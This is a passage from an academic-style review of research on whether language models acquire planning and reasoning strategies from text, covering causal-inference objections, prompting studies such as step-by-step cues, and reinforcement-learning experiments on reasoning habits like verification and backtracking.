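The most general objection comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect. His paper *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of question. Questions of association concern what one fact suggests about another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Questions of intervention concern what would happen if someone did something. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened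 if someone had acted differently.

Pearl argues that no amount of observational data can show what an intervention would do, and that a system which only fits its data will never learn more than associations. For example, a shop's sales records don't show what would happen if it doubled its prices tomorrow, because past price rises may have happened in quite different conditions. If Pearl is right, a model trained only to predict could never learn what its own actions would do, and so could hardly plan.

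Lampinen and colleagues accept the logic but deny that it applies to text. A scientific paper reports what happened when somebody intervened, and its results are still evidence from an intervention even if the reader wasn't in the laboratory. The same is true of a forum post that says "I reinstalled the driver and the crashes stopped". A model can also intervene itself once it acts as an agent, as Lampinen's networks did.

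Pearl has since accepted much of this. Mackenzie (2023) asked him in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* whether machine learning was still stuck at the level of association. Pearl said it no longer was, because the data is now text, which can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

But he still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He had coaxed it into working out that a prisoner would still have died if one of two riflemen had held fire. He expected to have to coax it again through a problem with the same structure about inoculations, because "It won't generalize." He also said that a machine that learns chess by reinforcement can't infer anything about a move it hasn't tried.

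Lampinen's results count against the general form of both claims. The networks used a connection that never occurred in training. They also sometimes had to choose a setting they had not tried. In the three-variable case, for example, the learner had only set B to 4, but the best action was to set it to −4. The results show that learning by imitation doesn't rule out this ability, but they don't show that ChatGPT had it in 2023, because these were specialised networks in tiny worlds.

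### Copying someone who knows more

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, identify a problem that remains even when the data contains many actions and their results. Suppose one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that include the expert's choices and rewards but leave out what the expert knew. It learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize.

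When the model then has to choose for itself, it correctly picks a box at random but predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. The expert's choice was good evidence of where the prize was, and the model treats its own choice as equally good evidence, even though it was made at random. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

Their second example shows how the mistake can survive repeated failure. A player can pull any of five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose that a model imitating this expert pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The failure makes it three times less likely that lever 3 is the best. But if the model reads its own pull as the expert's, the pull makes it six times more likely:

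new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 2 × old odds.

The model becomes more confident even when it loses. In one simulation by Ortega and colleagues, it pulled lever 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won five times, although lever 1 was the best. The correct calculation leaves out the factor of 6, because a learner's own choice is not evidence about the levers. With that change, the simulated players tried various levers and mostly settled on the best one.

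In a language model's training text, people who write "I have booked the Grand Hotel" have usually booked it. A model that writes the sentence without having made a booking may then plan everything else as if the booking existed. More text would not help, because the records are already accurate but leave out something the writers knew.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone are generally not enough to train an agent that can replace an expert. They propose training with a teacher who watches the learner act and says at each step what an expert would have done, but no corpus provides this feedback.

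They also say the problem is small when the learner can observe enough to work out what the expert knew. This is why Lampinen's networks succeeded. The expert in the five-variable recordings knew nothing about the connections at the start and discovered them through experiments that the learner could see. A model that copies such an expert also learns to discover the connections before acting on them.

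The objection is therefore serious for text written by people who already knew the answer, such as a polished guide or a list of deadlines. It is much weaker for text in which people discover the answer as they write, such as a debugging thread. Most of the corpus is finished work, so the objection probably applies to most of it. Reinforcement learning can help because it rewards a model for what its own actions achieve, regardless of what the model assumed when it chose them.

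### Passing on ideas and having new ones

In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and the Berkeley developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describe large models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, that pass on what people have already found out. They argue that finding out something new requires contact with the world, which learning from text does not provide.

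One experiment tested whether people and models could solve everyday problems without the usual tool. For example, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and can choose between a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. The lid is more closely associated with coffee, but the plant pot would protect the hand. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85.2% of the time, and adults 95.7%. The models were almost as good as people at judging which objects go together, but much worse at choosing a useful substitute. In the coffee problem, they tended to choose the lid.

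In related experiments, four-year-olds played with a machine and worked out which blocks made it light up when placed on it. The researchers described the children's results to several language models, which struggled to draw the same conclusions. The models had not chosen the experiments, but this only partly explains their difficulty, because they had the same results to work with.

These scores come from 2022 and 2023 models, so they are little evidence about current ones, but the underlying claim does not depend on them. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that more data and computing power will not turn large models into intelligent agents, because people can build new models of a changing world, whereas these systems only reorganise what people have recorded. They allow that some other kind of artificial system might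 one day innovate. The position has not softened much since. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* calls it a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents, and Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, still describes abilities that AI lacks.

Even if this view is correct, it threatens premise 3 less than it seems to. If models are good at passing on culture, and planning strategies are part of culture, then models should be good at picking up planning strategies. They would still lack a way to find strategies that nobody has written down. But the two abilities overlap, because people write down methods of discovery as well as discoveries. "Change one thing at a time and see what happens" is old advice that a model can copy, and Lampinen's networks used a copied strategy of this kind to learn things that were not in any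 recording.

By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and found new results in cryptography, which is strong evidence against the view that large models can only transmit what people already know. Defenders of the view can reply that a proof is unusually easy to check and requires no contact with the physical world, unlike an improvised sleeve for a coffee cup. They can also point out that developers train the leading models by reinforcement learning as well as on text, so these models have had long practice at trying things and seeing what works. This second reply is reasonable, but it concedes that large models can do more than transmit. It leaves the narrower claim that imitation alone does not produce discoveries, and the evidence on that is thin. The model that learned Countdown by copying searches solved a few problems that none of the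 search methods it copied had solved, but only after it had practised.

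## What prompting studies show about strategies already learned

A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to answer. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so if adding a sentence to the prompt makes a model better at a task, the model must already have had whatever it needed to use that sentence. Prompting is therefore a quick way to look for strategies that a model has learned. But a prompt can also help for reasons that have little to do with learned strategies, which makes the results easy to misread.

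### Three ways a prompt can help

Suppose a model produces a poor conference timetable, but a much better one when the request ends with "work backward from the opening date". The added instruction may have elicited a strategy the model had already learned but would not have used without being asked. It may instead have supplied a strategy the model lacked. It may also have led to a longer answer, and the extra computation could help the model get the dates right whatever strategy it followed.

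Only elicitation is direct evidence that the model learned the strategy in training. Each pair of explanations needs its own control.

| Explanations | Comparison that separates them |
|---|---|
| Elicitation or supply | A short cue that names the strategy, against a full account of how to carry it out. If the cue works as well, the model already had the strategy. |
| Elicitation or computation | The cue, against the same amount of output without the strategy, such as a majority vote over several ordinary answers. If the vote does as well, computation can explain the gain. |
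| Supply or computation | The full account, against an equally long but irrelevant text, with equally long answers. If both help, the procedure itself did not matter. |

Few studies include all of these controls, and prompts alone cannot perfectly control for computation. Some researchers instead train models to write meaningless placeholder tokens in place of reasoning.

### "Let's think step by step"

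The best-known cue comes from Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write its reasoning, and then asked it for the final answer. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The cue raised its score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems.

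They also tried 15 other additions on MultiArith, some of them deliberately useless. These are some of the results:

| Text added after the question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
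| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| No addition | 17.7% |

"Let's think step by step" is unlikely to have supplied the strategy, because it doesn't explain how to divide up a word problem. The model had to work that out itself. The remark about the restaurant shows that adding words to the prompt is not enough. Prompts like that one are a weaker control for computation, since a model probably writes much less after "Abrakadabra!" than after an invitation to reason. But small models can also write at length, and they gained little or nothing from the cue. Extra output seems to help only if the model can fill it with useful steps.

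The cue made little difference on two sets of simpler arithmetic problems, and it lowered the score on a test of common sense from 68.8% to 64.6%. Eight worked arithmetic problems raised the MultiArith score to about 90%, but worked examples from the common-sense test raised it only to 27.0%. If the common-sense examples had taught the model to reason in steps generally, they ought to have helped about as much as the cue.

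The main weakness for premise 3 is that text-davinci-002 was not a base model. OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions, so it might have learned to reason on request during post-training. Kojima and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published account of that training describes nothing specially designed for multi-step reasoning, but they acknowledge that developers disclose little about their data.

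Their results for PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters, are more useful here. The cue raised its score from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The largest version of the original GPT-3, also a base model, improved too. Pretraining had therefore given these models some ability to work through a problem in steps, which they seldom used unless the prompt called for it. This is good evidence for premise 3, though the strategy is about the simplest one there is and doesn't include a way to decide which step comes first.

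### Asking for a plan

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested a cue closer to planning. They had examined 100 GSM8K answers that a later version of GPT-3 wrote after the step-by-step cue, and found that 12 of the 46 wrong answers left out a necessary step. So they told the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. In a longer version of the prompt, they also told it to pick out the relevant quantities and take care with intermediate calculations.

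Across six sets of arithmetic problems, the average score was 70.4% with the step-by-step cue, 72.9% with the planning cue and 76.7% with the longer version. Nobody had told the model what a plan for a word problem looks like, but 90 of 100 sampled answers contained one, so the prompts elicited a strategy the model had already learned. Answers with a missing step fell from 12 in 100 to 10 with the planning cue and 7 with the longer version, while misunderstandings of the question hardly changed.

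The other wordings Wang and colleagues tried suggest that planning mattered more than detail. When the prompt told the model to pick out the quantities but did not mention a plan, the model scored 50.5% on GSM8K, below its 56.4% with the plain step-by-step cue. With the longer prompt, which also asked for a plan, it scored 59.3%. These differences are small, however, and wording alone also affected the scores. On a set of algebra problems, three versions of the longer prompt that all asked for a plan scored between 42.9% and 46.0%, and Wang and colleagues used the best one in their main comparison.

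Extra computation had a much larger effect than planning. When the model answered each GSM8K question ten times and its most common answer was used, the step-by-step cue scored 70.7%, about 14 points more than with a single answer. The longer planning prompt scored 73.7% under the same procedure, so planning still added three points. Comparing one planned answer with ten unplanned ones would have made planning look useless.

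In *Self-Discover*, Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024) let a model choose strategies from a list of 39. The list included breaking a problem into smaller parts, finding a way to measure progress, and imagining that the current best solution is completely wrong. The model saw a few examples of a task without the answers and selected the strategies that seemed useful. It then reworded them to suit the task, so that "break the problem into sub-problems" might become an instruction to do each arithmetic operation in order. It turned the reworded strategies into an outline, which it filled in for every problem of that type.

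| Task | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4, plan and solve | GPT-4, own outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 varied reasoning tasks | 75% | 73% | 81% |
| Choosing an action from what people know and believe | 52% | 53% | 85% |
| Competition mathematics | 71% | 70% | 73% |

In the second row, a general instruction to make a plan added almost nothing, while an outline made for the task added more than 30 points. GPT-4 must have known how to turn vague advice into something it could act on, because the list contained only a sentence or two about each strategy. It got some help with the format from an outline that a person had written for a different task.

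Zhou and colleagues also roughly controlled for computation. On two of the tasks, GPT-4 did better with its outline than with a vote over ten step-by-step answers or a vote over answers that each used a different strategy from the list. The second kind of vote took about 40 times as many calls to the model as the outline did. The outlines made each prompt and answer longer, so they saved less computation than the number of calls suggests. But it is hard to explain the result by computation alone.

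In one case from the same paper, the prompt seems to have supplied a strategy rather than elicited one the model had already learned. Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, wrote poor outlines. Given outlines that GPT-4 had written, it scored 52% on a task about ambiguous pronouns, against 42% with the step-by-step cue. It could evidently follow an outline that it could not produce, so having a strategy is a matter of degree.

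A good strategy also did not guarantee the right answer. Zhou and colleagues checked 200 outlines Google's PaLM 2-L had written for mathematics problems and judged 87.5% of them correct. In about three quarters of the 99 problems the model got wrong, the outline was sound but the model made a mistake in carrying it out, usually in a calculation. Sometimes using an outline lowered the score. On arithmetic with several steps, GPT-4 scored 92% with the plain cue and 70% with its outline.

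### Learning from a written review

An agent that can retry a task can use a self-improvement strategy. In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent attempted a task, found out whether it had succeeded, and wrote a short review of what had gone wrong. The review then went into the prompt for the next attempt. A conference organiser does much the same when she reads last year's list of mistakes before she starts. The model's parameters did not change, so any improvement had to come from reading its own notes.

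Over 12 rounds, these agents beat strong alternatives by 22 percentage points on household tasks in a text-based game. They gained 20 points on questions that require combining several facts, and up to 11 on programming problems. The models wrote usable reviews on request, which suggests that they had learned something about how people analyse failures. But the method also gives the agent extra attempts and feedback on each one. Isolating the value of the strategy would require comparing these agents with ones that get the same attempts and feedback but write no reviews.

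Outside feedback is essential when models revise their reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could review and correct their reasoning without it. The models struggled, and their answers sometimes got worse. One likely reason is that a request to reconsider suggests something is wrong, so a model that cannot tell good reasoning from bad may abandon a correct answer.

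The two results are compatible. Reviewing one's work takes both a routine (go back, look for the mistake, fix it) and the ability to recognise a mistake. The models of 2023 could carry out the routine, which is common in the writing they learned from. They lacked a reliable way to spot the error, and feedback such as a failed program or a locked door in a game made up for that. Developers have since trained models to check their reasoning as they write it, so these results don't show that current models can't correct themselves. Still, given Huang and colleagues' result, the phrase "let me double-check that" shouldn't be taken as evidence that a model is checking.

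### When examples teach only their own problem

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) most directly challenges the idea that a prompt can supply a general planning strategy. The study tested two leading models of the time on Blocksworld, a standard planning test in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, using stacks of different heights. The prompts contained worked examples with the reasoning written out, and ranged from very general advice to examples for one narrow type of problem, such as building a single stack.

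The examples helped substantially only when they were very similar to the test problem. Even then, the benefit soon shrank as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. A person who understood the procedure for three blocks could apply it to ten, perhaps with a few mistakes. The models appeared to be matching the pattern of the examples rather than learning the procedure.

The prompt supplied the strategy here, so the failure is weak evidence about strategies that models had already learned. It also conflicts with Lampinen's test, in which Chinchilla extended an experimental strategy to an unfamiliar feature, though only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. Plan length may explain the difference. Chinchilla needed only a few moves whatever the feature was, while a taller stack needs a longer plan, and each added step is another chance to lose track of the blocks.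 Stechly's result could therefore come partly from poor execution, like the mathematics mistakes that Zhou and colleagues found in solutions with sound outlines.

### Why the cue stopped working

The step-by-step cue now helps much less than it did in 2022. Meincke and colleagues (2025) found in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* that it slightly raised average scores for models not specially trained to reason, but also made their answers more variable, so that they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer to answer. Many recent models reasoned in steps even without the cue.

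In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared three models of similar size on GSM8K. Mathstral specializes in mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 is a general model that is strong in mathematics, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without a particular emphasis on mathematics.

| Model | Question only | With step-by-step cue | With eight worked examples |
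|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 79.8% |

The cue added 14 points for Llama but only about 2 for each of the others. Llama sometimes began with a wrong answer and then produced reasoning that led back to it, even after reaching the right number along the way. Mathstral usually laid out its steps first without the cue. These figures suggest that a cue adds little when a model already uses the strategy by default.

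They could also reflect a ceiling effect, since a model that scores 88.6% has little room to improve. But that explains only part of the pattern, because the cue removed about 43% of Llama's errors and only 14% of Mathstral's, although Mathstral was still getting one question in six wrong.

Worked examples lowered Mathstral's score considerably. Pushkin and colleagues think the drop came from Mathstral copying the examples' style. When they replaced the examples with solutions Mathstral had generated, its score rose back to 83.3%, almost the same as with no examples.

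*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest control for whether the examples in a prompt supply the strategy. Every prompt in the tests told the model to reason step by step, and some added eight worked examples. The examples did not improve the reasoning of strong recent models. Cheng and colleagues then shuffled the words in the examples, or replaced half or all of them with "XXX". In most cases this made little difference, especially for the largest model, so in those cases the models were not learning a strategy from the examples.

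Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, did benefit from real examples. Their prompts already included the instruction to reason in steps, so the examples added something the instruction could not elicit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models acquired these reasoning patterns in training. The researchers also found that earlier comparisons were flawed because common scoring programs took the last number in a response and missed correct answers that the model had put in a box. Examples had seemed to improve reasoning partly because they showed models where to put the answer.

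A strategy that once needed a prompt can therefore become automatic within a few years. This change does not show that models learned the strategy from human writing, because developers deliberately trained many of them on step-by-step solutions, and the web now contains many answers from earlier models that reasoned this way. The base-model results from 2022 are better evidence about human text because they predate most of this material.

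### Procedures from people and from models

Agents now often use "skills", folders of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with programs and templates. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help by testing 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks in areas such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most of the tasks would take a specialist at least an hour. With skills that people had selected, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%.

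One task was to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without help, agents invented their own statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the standard method used by US government hydrologists and explained how to run it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. Here the skill clearly supplied a method rather than prompting agents to use one they already knew. Gains were also largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), where models have probably seen far more relevant text in training.

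For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own skills. A fresh session of the same model then used them to do the task.

| Agent | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Skills people selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

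In ten of the twelve runs that Li and colleagues examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. With Claude Code, the agent sometimes used up the run writing the skill before it had produced a solution. The loss from self-written skills is therefore not proof that models cannot put their own know-how into words. *SoK* (2026) reports that this loss was only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, so its size depends heavily on the set-up.

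Some of the self-written skills were wrong. One confidently gave millimetres as the unit for a scanned object's coordinates, and both agents that used it submitted a mass off by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the test to also accept answers based on millimetres. The best self-written skill listed the exact faults in the program the agent had to repair, so it was not really a skill. A model seems to be worst at writing procedures where it most needs them, because it can't write down what it hasn't learned.

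The gains from human-selected skills probably overstate how much such skills help in general. The organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and chose skills much better than the average one in circulation. They also acknowledge that they did not compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gain, though, since the longest skills added only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short and medium ones. That comparison is rough because only five tasks had such long skills.

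Skills also made performance worse on 13 tasks. On one that involved scheduling exams, a generic recipe seems to have displaced a better approach that the models already had, much as GPT-4's outline harmed its arithmetic. Agents also have trouble picking the right skill, as did Schoenfeld's student who ignored the list beside her. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 of the same tasks and found that success rates fell substantially when agents had to decide whether to load a skill, and fell further when irrelevant skills were mixed in with the useful ones.

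Most of these skills contain specialist methods, file formats and warnings rather than planning strategies. *SkillsBench* therefore shows that agents can use a written procedure they are given. It is much weaker evidence about whether they learned general strategies from their training corpus, though their ability to fit an unfamiliar method into a task lasting hours suggests that they already had some way of organising the work.

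### Whether models know what they know

Choosing a strategy, dropping one that isn't working and finding one's own mistakes all depend on metacognition. Metacognition is hard to measure by asking a model about it, because the model's training text includes many descriptions of people feeling unsure, and it can produce another when asked. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, instead used a method from animal research, a game in which self-knowledge improves the score.

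In one game, the model had a simulated teammate and saw how well that teammate did on 50 questions. It could then answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, and the aim was for the team to get as many right as possible. A model with some sense of its own confidence should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself. Some questions look hard, so Ackerman adjusted for visible signs of difficulty.

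Some of the models used an internal signal of confidence, but only weakly. The correlation between a model's internal uncertainty and its decisions to pass was at most about 0.5, and results varied between question sets. The models also relied heavily on how hard a question looked. Newer models did better.

In a second game, Ackerman told the model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to predict what it would have said. Only three models, all from OpenAI, succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that simpler tactics could not explain. Ackerman concludes that post-training plays an important part, and cannot rule out that it taught models facts about their own abilities.

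A weak signal of confidence would help to explain why models struggle to correct themselves, since a model that can barely distinguish its doubtful answers from its sound ones will often revise the wrong ones. Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared the reasoning of 18 models with that of people thinking aloud and found a related gap. People spent more of their time managing their own thinking. Models had useful habits but often failed to use them unprompted, and on loosely defined problems they narrowed their approach when they needed to broaden it. Prompting a model to use the habits that suited a problem sometimes improved its results a great deal and sometimes made them worse.

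One might expect this from a learner that got its strategies from text, because writers often describe a technique but less often record deciding to use it. Post-training could equally be responsible, for example if it rewarded confident answers, and researchers can't distinguish these explanations by prompting.

### What only training experiments can settle

Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, defend prompting as a kind of behavioural science and observe that prompting first revealed nearly every major ability credited to language models. Behavioural science is an apt comparison for premise 3, and its drawbacks apply too. A psychologist can learn from behaviour that an animal can plan for tomorrow's breakfast without learning how it acquired that ability.

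Prompting can show that a model has a usable strategy if a brief cue works, irrelevant cues don't, and extra computation alone can't match the cue's effect. Testing the cue on unusual problems can also show how far the strategy carries over. Prompting is much worse at showing that a model lacks a strategy, because a different wording might have brought it out. GPT-3 would have seemed barely able to reason if judged only by its scores on word problems without the step-by-step cue.

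Prompting a finished model does not show where it learned a strategy, because the model will respond to the prompt in the same way wherever it learned the strategy. Prompting a base model rules out its own post-training as the source, but the model may still have learned the strategy from text that earlier models wrote.

To find out what the text contributed, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on corpora with and without a given strategy, then prompt both. If the model trained without the text planned worse on its own but just as well after a short cue, that would mean models learn the habit of using the strategy from the text, but get the ability from somewhere else. If the cue failed but a full description made it plan as well as the other model, that would mean models learn the strategy itself from the text. If even the description didn't help, the model would have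 lost something more basic than a technique, such as the ability to follow a procedure at all.

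## How reinforcement learning builds on habits learned from text

A cue in a prompt brings out a strategy for one answer. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so a strategy that once needed a cue can become a habit. But training can reward only what the model tries, and its early attempts come from what it learned by predicting text.

### Too rare to reward

Suppose a model uses some strategy successfully in a fraction p of its attempts. Over n attempts, the expected number of successful uses is np, and the chance that there are none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). A training run with 250 rounds, 256 problems per round and four attempts per problem has 256,000 attempts in total.

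| The model succeeds with the strategy in one attempt out of | Expected successes in the run | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 256 | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 26 | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 77% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.026 | 97% |

If one attempt in a million succeeded, the training run would probably end without any successes to learn from. If one in 100,000 succeeded, there would be two or three, and what the model learned from the rest of training could easily outweigh what it learned from them.

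The calculation assumes that p stays fixed, but training changes it. Suppose a strategy combines two habits, each of which appears independently in one attempt in a thousand. Both appear together in one attempt in a million. If training on easier problems rewards each habit separately until it appears in one attempt in ten, the combination will appear in one in a hundred. Training can therefore reach strategies that the original model would almost never have produced, as long as intermediate steps are rewarded.

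Penalties can also help, because making failed attempts less likely makes other outputs more likely. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps using only penalties for wrong answers. Their method is unusual in that it leaves the question out when it updates the model. After training, the model wrote 6.54 times as many reflections on its own reasoning and changed its approach 14.89 times as often. The training did not reward reflection, so Tan and colleagues infer that it activated something the model already had. The model could have acquired these habits in earlier post-training as well as from its corpus.

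### Two models and one puzzle

The same reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for the reason using Countdown, the number game from the earlier search experiments. In their example, a player has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and can do so with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They counted four habits:

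- Verification means checking a result against what the problem requires. For example, 25 + 3 + 4 makes 32, but a check shows that it leaves out the 30.
- Backtracking means giving up on an approach that isn't working and trying another, as a player would after noticing the unused 30.
- Subgoal setting means choosing an intermediate result to aim for, such as making 8 from 25, 30 and 3.
- Backward chaining means reasoning from the goal towards the starting point. Since 32 is 8 × 4, a player who sets the 4 aside needs to make 8 from the rest.

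Backward chaining is how the conference organiser gets from the opening date to the call for papers.

Gandhi and colleagues gave the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning to two base models with about three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write much longer and more accurate answers, and it reached a final score of about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

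As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama hardly did either at any point. Qwen had also shown all four habits more often than Llama before training began. It even showed them more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so size alone does not produce them.

Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Counting such comments can therefore miss cases where a model still checks its attempts without commenting on them.

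### Giving Llama the habits

The comparison could not show that these habits caused the gap, because Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. So Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained Llama to imitate chosen examples, which they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote solutions to 1,200 puzzles, following instructions to use some habits and avoid others. The researchers trained on 1,000 of these. They also made two sets without useful reasoning, one with the reasoning left empty and one with placeholder text as long as the real solutions.

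| What Llama imitated before reinforcement learning | Result afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Solutions showing all four habits | As good as Qwen or better |
| Solutions with the same habits but wrong answers | The same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder text | About 30–35% |

The placeholder text gave Llama practice at writing longer answers but no method for using the extra length, so length alone cannot explain the improvement. More surprisingly, Claude's failed solutions also helped, because they still showed how to try something, check it and go back. Reinforcement learning could then reward the attempts in which Llama did this successfully.

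When Llama had learned all four habits, the training also led it to use backtracking and verification more, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less. The habits that declined are arguably the closest to planning, but they persisted when the examples had combined them only with backtracking. Trying another sum in Countdown takes almost no effort, whereas an event organiser can't book ten venues to see which one works. Practice on short puzzles may therefore strengthen different habits from the ones long projects need.

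After imitating the empty examples, Qwen stopped exploring the four habits during reinforcement learning. This complements the Llama results, because the researchers discouraged habits that Qwen already had.

### Putting the habits into pretraining text

Claude's examples were all about Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues next tried more general text. They used a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to count the four habits in 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even there, as one would expect if most pages show finished work.

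The researchers then selected two groups of OpenWebMath documents, one that showed the habits and one that showed little sign of them. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, producing 8.3 million tokens for each. They continued pretraining one copy of Llama on each set, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both. The copy trained on text with the habits did about as well as Qwen, while the other improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama.

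This supports premises 3 and 4 more directly than the prompting studies do. The two sets had the same length and layout and both contained mathematics, but they differed greatly in how they affected what the model gained from practice. Both were also tiny, which matters for any attempt to filter such text out. The 200 billion tokens of web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted would hold about 24,000 sets of this size.

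The experiment is weaker evidence about human writing. Qwen-2.5-32B was instructed to include the habits in the rewritten thoughts only for the rich set. Some of the habits therefore came from Qwen, and nobody knows how well the original pages would have worked. Llama also trained on this text at the end of its pretraining, in a convenient layout, and might have learned less from the same passages scattered through a large corpus.

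### Beyond Countdown

Countdown is a game of trial and error, so it may exaggerate the value of backtracking. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on three puzzles. Arc 1D, in which the player works out the rule that changes one row of cells into another, was the easiest for their models, followed by Countdown and then Sudoku. The researchers used simple programs to write solutions with a chosen number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good step. They trained models to imitate these solutions, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The table shows the final scores of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

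| Wrong turns in each example | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| One | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

The best number of wrong turns rose with difficulty, from none for Arc 1D to one for Countdown and at least five for Sudoku. On Countdown, too many wrong turns led to a worse score than none. The Sudoku scores of zero show how unstable the training could be, since a larger Qwen model scored 20.8% and 28.0% with the same examples. Even so, backtracking clearly does not help on every task.

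Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 63.0% on Countdown after imitating examples with one wrong turn and 37.6% after imitating examples with none. Qwen's scores were close to these in both cases. Gandhi and colleagues had found a gap between the two model families, but it almost disappeared once both models had imitated the same examples. These were instruction-tuned models rather than base models, so the comparison is not exact.

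Sudoku also shows what happens when success is too rare to reward. Before training, the Qwen model solved none of the test puzzles. Reinforcement learning without any examples left its reward stuck at 0.1, the bonus for formatting the answer correctly.

Cai, Wang and colleagues confirmed that examples with wrong answers can help. But when they paired each solution with the wrong puzzle, later training became extremely ineffective. To be useful, the reasoning has to be about the problem at hand, even if it reaches the wrong answer.

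In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) looked beyond puzzles to mathematics, science, code, logic, simulation and data tables. Their models first imitated 10,000 mathematical solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. They then practised by reinforcement learning, first on mathematics and then on all six subjects together. Qwen3-4B averaged 61.3%, compared with 55.1% when it practised all six subjects from the start. The full course also increased habits such as verification and backtracking.

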